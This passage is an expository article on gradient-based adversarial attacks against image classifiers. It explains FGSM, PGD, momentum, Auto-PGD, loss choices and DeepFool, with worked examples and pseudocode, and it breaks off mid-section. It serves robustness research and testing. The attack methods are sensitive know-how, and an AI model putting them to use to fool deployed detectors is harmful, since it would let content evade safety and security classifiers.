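# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and the decision boundary: how they cross it, why their paths look irregular, and whether crossing is enough

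## Classifiers, decision boundaries and small changes that alter the label

A gradient-based adversarial attack alters an input to a machine-learning classifier, a little at a time, until the classifier gives a different answer. The attacker chooses each alteration using derivatives computed from the classifier. Most of the research concerns images, where the total change can be too faint for a person to notice. Engineers use the attacks to measure how easily a classifier fails and to train classifiers that fail less easily. Researchers disagree about whether the attacks also reveal why a classifier gives the answers it does. The dispute is easiest to follow by picturing a space of all possible images, a boundary that divides it, and a path that crosses the boundary.

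### Scores, margins and the boundary

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness of every pixel in each colour channel and returns a score for each class. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the usual input is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Training sets the classifier's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function. After that the function stays fixed, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

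The margin of an input is the score of its correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Writing $z_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on input $x$, and $y$ for the correct class,

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x).$$

The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal, so a tiny change to the input can change the predicted class. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, define the boundary without scores, as the set of points for which every neighbourhood, however small, contains two inputs with different predicted classes. The two definitions agree unless two classes tie over a whole region.

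Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, use the simple example of a two-pixel image that a model labels either dog or cat. If each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, every possible image is a point in a square, and a line through the square separates the dog region from the cat region. Suppose the dog score exceeds the cat score by $3a + b - 2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two brightness values. The boundary is then the line $3a + b = 2$. A dog image at $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.4$ has a score margin of 0.2, and an attacker who wants the label "cat" must move it across the line. A real classifier's boundary bends and has thousands of dimensions (one fewer than the space around it), but the attacker's task is the same.

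The margin is a difference between scores, so it is not a reliable measure of distance to the boundary. Multiplying every score by ten makes every margin ten times larger but leaves the boundary where it was. The literature uses "margin" for both quantities. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) reserve "margin" for the distance from an input to the boundary and call the score difference the "logit margin". They warn that a larger score difference need not mean a greater distance. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) notes that computing the exact distance is intractable in general for deep networks, so researchers use attacks instead. The size of the change made by a successful attack is an upper bound on the distance.

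### How large a change

The perturbation is the difference between the attacked input and the original, and a norm measures its size as a single number. Most work in the field uses one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The nearest boundary point depends on the norm. In the two-pixel example, lowering both pixels by 0.05 puts the dog image exactly on the line, and no change with a smaller $\ell_\infty$ norm reaches it. The $\ell_2$ norm of this change is about 0.071. Lowering the first pixel by 0.06 and the second by 0.02 also reaches the line, with a smaller $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.063.

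The budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use under the chosen norm. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common setting for CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Digital images normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. Even if all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is only about 1.7, while two images with random pixel values are typically more than 22 apart.

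### What full access to the weights allows

In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attacker with full knowledge of the model "white-box". Such an attacker can run the classifier on any input and differentiate its loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Training computes how the loss responds to each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to each input value. These partial derivatives form the loss gradient, which has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image and takes a single backward pass through the network to compute. A sign-gradient attack uses only the sign of each entry to decide whether to raise or lower the corresponding input value, and changes every value by the same amount.

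The gradient supplies a direction, and a perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. For the median pair, a gradient-based attack found a label-changing perturbation for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, with $\ell_2$ lengths up to five times that of the smallest successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for only 2.6% of these images. At ten times the length, the share rose to 41%, so random noise can work on small pictures if it is large enough. On ImageNet photographs, with a standard network called ResNet50, noise at ten times the length succeeded on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

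Few real attackers have access to a model's weights. NIST justifies the white-box assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. It also describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which attackers evaded detection using cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. Gradient-based attacks are mainly a testing tool, and much of the debate about them concerns what they measure.

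### The discovery and the usual definition

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues brought the phenomenon to wide attention in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change, in the $\ell_2$ norm, that would make a deep network assign a chosen wrong class to an image. The changes they found were too small to see. In one set of demonstrations, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples and observed that a perturbation made for one network often caused another to misclassify the image too, an effect now called transfer. NIST points to earlier work, from 2004, on evading spam filters, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently developing gradient-based attacks in 2013.

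Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that lead a model to an incorrect answer. The word "incorrect" hides a choice. Let $f$ be the classifier's prediction, $c$ the true label, $x$ the original image and $x'$ the altered one. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out three conditions in use:

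- the prediction has changed, $f(x') \neq f(x)$;
- the new prediction differs from the true label of the original, $f(x') \neq c(x)$;
- the new prediction differs from the true label of the altered image, $f(x') \neq c(x')$.

For an accurate classifier the three nearly coincide, provided that a small perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, so that $c(x') = c(x)$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this the proximity assumption. An attack program can check the first two conditions, but it does not compute $c(x')$, so in practice the researcher assumes the third. That assumption fails for any perturbation that changes the image's true label.

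### Two ways to "follow" a boundary

People often say that an attack "follows" the decision boundary, which can mean two different movements. In the first, the attack moves toward the boundary and crosses it. It starts at or near the original image, and each step raises the loss, which tends to shrink the margin until it turns negative. In the second, the attack starts from an input that already has the wrong label, perhaps far from the original, and moves along the boundary to search for a point closer to the original.

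*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced a method that moves along the boundary using only the predicted labels, and Brendel and colleagues later built a version that uses gradients. Most sign-gradient attacks instead move toward the boundary and cross it. With a fixed budget, they may continue well past it, since the loss keeps rising on the far side. These attacks are not designed to trace the boundary, so their paths do not follow its shape.

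Attacks are also commonly divided by goal. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, separate fixed-budget attacks, which search for a perturbation within a given $\epsilon$ that causes an error, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes one. The two divisions do not match exactly, because some minimum-norm attacks also approach the boundary from the original image's side.

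### Where real images are supposed to lie

A grid of random pixel values looks like television static. Real images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, and researchers usually express this by assuming that they lie near a thin, low-dimensional region called the natural-image manifold. A change to an image is on-manifold if the image stays near that region and off-manifold otherwise.

Salvatore and colleagues provide evidence for the assumption. They estimate that the images of a single CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 independent ways, out of 3,072 dimensions. Their estimator gives values that are too low unless the sample is enormous, so 20 is better treated as a lower bound. If the estimate is even roughly right, leaving the manifold is very easy, because a random direction has, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along a 20-dimensional surface.

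Nobody has an equation for the manifold, however, so researchers use stand-ins. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) takes the manifold to be the set of images that a generative network can produce. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) approximates a return to it with operations as simple as resizing the image or reducing its number of brightness levels. Whether a perturbation counts as off-manifold may therefore depend on which stand-in the researchers used.

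### Success rate and robust accuracy

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs whose predicted label the attack changes. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the strongest attack changes the label of 570 of those. The success rate is 570 out of 950, or 60%, and the robust accuracy is 380 out of 1,000, or 38%.

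Papers define this rate differently too. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar image recognition, counts only inputs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, as above. Cinà and colleagues divide by all inputs and count the initial errors as successes, which would give 62% in the same example. They also caution that the rate is very sensitive to $\epsilon$, since an attack that looks strong at one budget may do poorly at another.

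In principle, robust accuracy counts an image only if no perturbation within the budget can change its label. Salvatore and colleagues point out that, because no one can try every perturbation, the measured figure is an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. For ordinary classifiers, the measured figure is often already 0%. A standard network in their study labelled 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

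### The criticism

Critics of gradient-based attacks agree that the attacks change the label. They object that the path bends irregularly, that the perturbation looks like noise, and that a changed label is weak evidence of anything.

Attack designers try to correct the irregular path. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, lists several methods for steadying the direction of the steps. One averages the current gradient with the gradient at an anticipated next point, and another penalises gradient signs that flip between consecutive steps. Liu and colleagues' diagnosis is that the steps accumulate off-manifold components, so the path crosses the boundary of the model that supplied the gradients but misses that of another model trained for the same task.

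The complaint that adversarial perturbations look like noise comes mostly from people who want explanations. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) lists a disadvantage of adversarial examples: a person cannot tell what the added noise means or why it changes the prediction. Researchers also contrast adversarial examples with counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs meant to show a person what would have changed the classifier's decision. A useful counterfactual for a face labelled "not smiling" would show a changed mouth. An adversarial perturbation is often barely visible and can resemble a random pattern, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) makes this point only about undefended models,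 which leaves open whether the noise comes from the attack or from the classifier.

Researchers rely heavily on label changes to evaluate attacks. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, names success rate as the primary metric for attacks on classifiers. But Zaher and colleagues observe that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations arise from the same optimisation problem, which is to find an input close to the original that the classifier assigns to a different class. A meaningful edit and a meaningless one can both solve this problem and produce the same new label. Checking whether the result stayed on the data manifold is not enough to tell them apart, because some adversarial examples also lie on the manifold.

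## How sign-gradient attacks carry an input across the boundary

The simplest sign-gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes the image in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014. Most later sign-gradient attacks repeat this step many times, adjusting its size or direction.

### Deriving the sign step

Let $J(x, y)$ be the loss on image $x$ with correct class $y$, let $g$ be the loss gradient at $x$, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker's problem is

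$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x + \delta, y).$$

For a deep network nobody has a formula for the answer. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with its linear approximation around $x$:

$$J(x + \delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

The attacker can only influence the sum. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets each $\delta_i$ take any value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, whatever the other entries do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one entry at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = \epsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, the best choice is $\delta_i = -\epsilon$. Together these choices give

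$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g),$$

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$.

The attack therefore uses the sign because the budget is $\ell_\infty$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the same calculation gives a step along the gradient itself. The sign step moves a pixel with a tiny derivative as far as one with a huge derivative, so it generally points in a different direction from the gradient.

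### Four pixels, then thousands

Take a classifier with two classes whose margin is a weighted sum of four pixel values, with weights 0.5, −1, 0.25 and 0.75. For an image with pixel values 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the margin is

$$0.3 - 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.6.$$

The loss rises as the margin falls, so each entry of the loss gradient has the opposite sign to the corresponding weight. A sign step of size $e$ lowers the first, third and fourth pixels by $e$ and raises the second by $e$. Every one of these changes reduces the margin, by $e$ times the absolute value of the weight:

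$$m = 0.6 - e\,(0.5 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.6 - 2.5e.$$

The label changes once $e$ passes 0.24. No other perturbation with the same $\ell_\infty$ size lowers the margin more, because this margin is linear.

A change of 0.24 is about a quarter of the brightness range, which anyone would notice, but the required change shrinks as the number of pixels grows. The sign step changes each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ and lowers the margin by $\epsilon a n$, where $a$ is the average absolute weight. In the example, $a$ is 0.625. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, so with the same average weight and the same margin of 0.6, a step of about 0.0003 would be enough. That is less than a tenth of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale.

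This calculation exaggerates somewhat, because margins also tend to grow with the number of pixels that contribute to them. If the contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel, a typical margin grows as $\sqrt{n}$, and the required step shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. The CIFAR-10 picture would then need a step of about two brightness levels and an ImageNet photograph about a third of one level, both still too small to see.

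The same arithmetic explains why random noise is much weaker. If every pixel moves up or down by $e$ at random, the effects on the margin mostly cancel. If the four weights are repeated across 3,072 values, the sign step changes the margin about 50 times as much as typical random noise of the same $\ell_\infty$ size.

### One step on real networks

For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM is exactly optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the attacked ones, at a budget of 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. FGSM also worked on nonlinear networks. At the same budget, one with several layers misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

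Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linearity assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. The original image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and a line in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result rules out the strict version, in which both images share one linear region. But FGSM can still succeed if the loss keeps rising along the line, which can happen across many regions if the slope changes little from one to the next.

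The linear approximation becomes less accurate as the step gets longer. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 50,000 images. At their smallest budget, two brightness levels, FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy by half. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level until the budget reached 32, so a step 16 times as long did almost no further damage. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) suggest that the linear assumption may not hold when the distortion is large, in which case the gradient at the original image poorly predicts how the loss changes far from it.

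The perturbation from a single step is also easy for a classifier to recognise. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) while testing adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked inputs so that it resists them. A classifier trained on FGSM images got 76.6% of unaltered images right but 86% to 89% of FGSM images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and they believe the classifier learned to infer the label from such a simple, predictable change. They called this label leaking and advised against using FGSM to measure robustness.

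### Repeating the step

Kurakin and colleagues proposed the basic iterative method, which takes a short sign step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats. After each step, it clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid brightness range.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the procedure as an instance of projected gradient descent (PGD), a general method for optimisation under constraints. Here the attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed. The projection sends a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, that is the same operation as clipping each pixel. In practice PGD differs from the basic iterative method mainly in its starting point, which is a random image within the budget. Both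 fit in a few lines:

```
input: image x, correct label y, budget eps, step size a, steps N

x_adv = x                                # basic iterative method
x_adv = x + random values in [-eps, eps] # PGD uses this line instead

repeat N times:
    g     = gradient of loss(x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + a * sign(g)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)   # stay within the budget
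    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)               # remain a valid image

return x_adv
```

The step size and number of steps determine how much a pixel can change direction. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and took slightly more steps than the budget required, such as ten steps for a budget of eight levels. A pixel whose gradient changes sign once can therefore still reach the edge of the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used the same budget but moved each value by two levels per step.

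Repeating the gradient step makes the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Their MNIST classifier was 98.8% accurate on unaltered images. FGSM reduced this only to 95.6%, while 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 random starts reduced it to 89.3%.

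The random start also let them study where the attack ends up. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several test images. For a given image, the final losses were nearly all alike, with no extreme outliers. But the final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles to each other. PGD therefore reliably reaches a certain level of loss for a given image, but can do so with very different perturbations.

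Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses than PGD. Yan and Yin's 2025 survey, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still describes PGD as the de facto standard. But researchers have found ways to improve the direction and size of its steps.

### Momentum

The basic iterative method uses only the gradient at the current image. If a pixel's derivative changes sign from one step to the next, the pixel moves back to where it was. Dong and colleagues added momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

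$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Here $g_t$ is the running total, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mu$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Suppose a pixel's scaled derivatives on three successive steps are 3, −2 and 3 in some small unit. Without momentum the pixel moves up, down and up. With $\mu = 1$ the totals are 3, 1 and 4, so it moves up every time. (This simplifies a little, because a different path would also produce different gradients.)

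Momentum makes almost no difference on the classifier that supplies the gradients, but it helps attacks transfer to other networks. With Inception v3 as the source, Dong and colleagues had a 100% success rate on that network with or without momentum. When they gave the same images to a related network, Inception v4, FGSM succeeded on 28.2%, the iterative method on 22.8% and the momentum method on 48.8%. Dong and colleagues attribute the iterative method's worse performance than single-step FGSM to overfitting, because greedily following one network's gradients leads to a local peak that other networks do not share. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds adaptive steps to eight momentum attacks and reports higher transfer rates.

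### Auto-PGD's step rule

PGD's fixed step size causes a different problem. A long step overshoots, and a short one may make too little progress in the available iterations. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss under PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that extremely small steps did not give better results. Their version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the attack, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

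Auto-PGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, long enough to take any pixel from one edge of the budget to the other. It combines each new step with the previous movement, giving them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. For a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so they come closer together as the run proceeds. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

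- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. The long early steps explore the whole region within the budget, and the shorter later steps refine the best image found.

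Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 classifiers designed to resist attack. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of them. On the classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had trained, it reached higher losses than fixed-step PGD with momentum, which tended to level off too early whatever its step size. This is evidence against the conjecture that PGD already finds nearly the best that gradients can offer, though the average gain in robust accuracy was small: 54.00% under Auto-PGD against 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often came out best. (Auto-PGD later served as a component of AutoAttack, their suite of standard tests.)

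### Crossing as a by-product

Each of these update rules computes a gradient of the loss, takes a step, and clips, with no term for the decision boundary. The four-pixel classifier shows what happens as the step grows. Its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, the standard cross-entropy loss for two classes.

| Step size | Margin | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | correct |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.53 | correct |
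| 0.24 | 0 | 0.69 | tie |
| 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.91 | wrong |

The loss passes smoothly through 0.69 at the boundary, and its gradient keeps the same sign at every pixel. With a budget of 0.40, the attack therefore continues past the crossing at 0.24 to the edge of the budget. The gradient grows after the crossing, because cross-entropy rises more steeply as the wrong label becomes more probable. An attacker can add a rule that stops at the first wrong label, and Yan and Yin describe a multi-step attack that does so, but the rule doesn't affect the direction of any step.

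With two classes, the loss rises exactly when the margin falls, but with more classes both can rise together. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class for one image a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, and the prediction is correct. If the correct class for a second image has 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the loss is only 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. An attack that moved from the second image to the first would raise the loss but make the prediction correct.

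A loss below $\log 2$, about 0.69, guarantees a correct prediction, since the correct class then has more than half the probability. A loss above $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, guarantees a wrong one. This threshold is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. Between these limits, the loss alone does not determine whether the prediction is correct. Kurakin and colleagues warn that none of their methods is guaranteed to produce a misclassified image.

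### Choosing the loss

Cross-entropy is the usual choice because most classifiers train on it. It is the negative logarithm of $p_y$, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \, \nabla_x z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. When the classifier is almost certain of the correct answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0. Every coefficient in the formula is then close to zero, and the gradient nearly vanishes.

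Taking the sign turns even a minute derivative into a full step, but a computer rounds sufficiently small numbers to zero, which has no sign. Croce and Hein showed that a published CIFAR-10 defence had looked robust because of the scale of its scores. In its original form, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero for correctly classified images, so PGD was ineffective. When they divided all the scores by a constant of up to 1,000, the boundary stayed where it was, but the gradients reappeared and robust accuracy under PGD was much lower.

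In targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, the gradient vanishes near the end of the path rather than at the start. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, divided these attacks into three stages. At first, the classifier has at least 90% confidence in some class other than the target. Cross-entropy works well here because its gradient approximately equals the difference between the gradients of the two classes' scores, so a step lowers the current class's score and raises the target's at full strength. In the middle stage, where no class reaches 90%, the gradient weakens. Once the classifier has high confidence in the target class, the gradient approaches zero.

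A targeted attack with cross-entropy stalls after it has crossed the boundary, well inside the target's region. This matters if the attacker wants an image that stays misclassified with a large margin, and Ozbulak and colleagues show that taking the sign of the gradient does not prevent this stall either. An untargeted attack on an overconfident classifier can stall before the input has moved at all, and only this kind of stall makes a classifier look robust when it is not.

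They also found that the iterative sign attack needed more iterations than the alternatives when they held the total perturbation equal. This is consistent with the derivation of the sign step, which assumes a limit on the largest change to any one pixel. A limit on the total change instead favours steps that concentrate on the pixels with the largest derivatives.

A margin loss, which is the negative of the margin, avoids the vanishing gradient because its gradient is the difference between two score gradients, with no probability multiplying it. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which made this loss popular, adds a cap so that the loss stops changing once the wrong class leads by a chosen amount. With the cap set at zero, the loss stops pushing the input once it reaches the boundary. Without the cap, the attack keeps pushing the input after it crosses, as an attack on cross-entropy does.

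The margin loss still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein proposed a variant, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5.

Their comparison on the 43 classifiers gives the following average robust accuracies, where a lower figure means a stronger attack:

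| Loss | Fixed-step PGD with momentum | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by four to five points, and changing the step rule lowered it by one or two. But the averages cover many defences, and cross-entropy is not always the weaker loss. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, 30 steps with a margin loss reduced accuracy to 46.8%, while 20 steps with cross-entropy reduced it to 45.8%. Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss made only a marginal difference on classifiers trained to resist $\ell_2$ attacks.

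Gradients can also point an attack in the wrong direction without vanishing. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network samples a label and receives a reward if the label is correct. On CIFAR-10, one small network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% for the same network trained conventionally. Its gradients were smaller and changed direction erratically between steps. But the reinforcement-trained network still misclassified adversarial images made on the conventional one. Misclassified images therefore existed within the budget, but PGD usually failed to find them using the network's own gradients.

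### The limit of very small steps

An iterative attack takes a finite number of jumps, so its path depends on the step size. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, asked what happens to the path as the steps become infinitely small. Let $u(t)$ be a curve that starts at the original image and changes no pixel by more than one unit of brightness per unit of time. At each moment the curve moves in a direction that raises the loss as fast as this speed limit allows:

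$$u'(t) \in \arg\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le 1} \; \langle v, \nabla_x J(u(t), y) \rangle.$$

When no entry of the gradient is zero, the only solution is $u'(t) = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. The iterative attack approximates this curve with a series of short straight segments, and FGSM with a single segment of length $\epsilon$. For the four-pixel classifier, the curve is a straight line that crosses the boundary at $t = 0.24$.

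Weigand and colleagues prove that the iterative attack converges to such a curve if the loss is differentiable and its gradient changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved. If the budget and the step both use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the result holds for a run of any length, even after pixels reach the edge of the budget. The proof relies on the fact that, for boxes, taking the sign step and then clipping gives the best point for the linearised loss among all those within both the step size and the budget. This property fails for $\ell_2$ budgets. For norms other than $\ell_\infty$, they prove convergence only up to time $\epsilon$, because until then the path cannot leave the budget and the projection has no effect.

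For a sequence of ever smaller step sizes, the theorem guarantees only that some subsequence of the attack's paths converges to a curve of this kind. Different subsequences could converge to different curves, because the curve need not be unique. For example, if the loss depends on only one of two pixels, the other can change or stay fixed without affecting how fast the loss rises, so both paths qualify.

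Their simplest example shows how a path with finite steps can differ from its limit. The input is a single value $x$, the loss is $-x^2/2$, and the path starts at $x = 1$. The limiting curve moves at constant speed to 0, where the loss peaks, and stops there. Sign steps of 0.3 go through 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, overshoot to −0.2, and then alternate between 0.1 and −0.2 forever. Smaller steps shrink the oscillation. Practical attacks are far from this limit. On CIFAR-10, each PGD step of Mądry and colleagues covers a quarter of the budget, and the first step of Auto-PGD covers twice the budget.

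Many standard image classifiers also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the gradient can jump where a unit switches on. Weigand and colleagues give an example with two input values, both starting at zero, and a loss of $x_2 + \max(x_1, 0.1)$. The derivative for $x_1$ is zero at the start, so the sign step leaves that value alone, even though raising it past 0.1 would increase the loss. A method that searched the whole box around the current point would find the higher loss once the box extended past $x_1 = 0.1$. Weigand and colleagues leave a fuller study of such networks to future work.

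## Attacks that seek the nearest boundary point or travel along the boundary

Sign-gradient attacks cross the decision boundary as a by-product of raising the loss. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the boundary point nearest to the original image, and the distance to that point measures how robust the classifier is at that image.

### The nearest point on a flat boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, a short calculation gives the exact answer. Let the margin be $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $w \cdot \delta$, so it reaches the boundary when $w \cdot \delta = -m(x)$. Any part of $\delta$ at right angles to $w$ adds length without changing the margin, so the shortest $\delta$ lies along $w$:

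$$\delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_2}.$$

In the four-pixel example, the margin is 0.6 and the squared norm of the weights is 1.875. The formula gives pixel changes of −0.16, 0.32, −0.08 and −0.24, with an $\ell_2$ length of about 0.438. The sign perturbation that just crosses the boundary moves every pixel by 0.24 and has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.48. It is longer in $\ell_2$ but smaller in $\ell_\infty$, since its largest single change is 0.24 instead of 0.32.

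Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended the formula to deep networks. Their attack treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest point on the resulting flat boundary, and recomputes the gradient there:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{m(x_i)}{\|\nabla m(x_i)\|_2^2}\, \nabla m(x_i).$$

DeepFool is a version of Newton's method for solving $m(x) = 0$. It stops when the label changes, usually within three steps. Because the steps can converge to the boundary without crossing it, DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02.

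The length of each DeepFool step is the margin divided by the norm of the margin's gradient. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the margin but not this ratio. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) analyses when the ratio is a good guide to distance. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the linear prediction for a step of length $d$ is wrong by at most $Ld^2/2$, so it is most reliable close to the boundary. If the gradient's norm is at least $\beta$ everywhere on the original side, the boundary is no farther away than $m(x)/\beta$. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the nearest point on a curved boundary, because each step uses only the current linear approximation.

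With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class $k$ and steps towards the closest:

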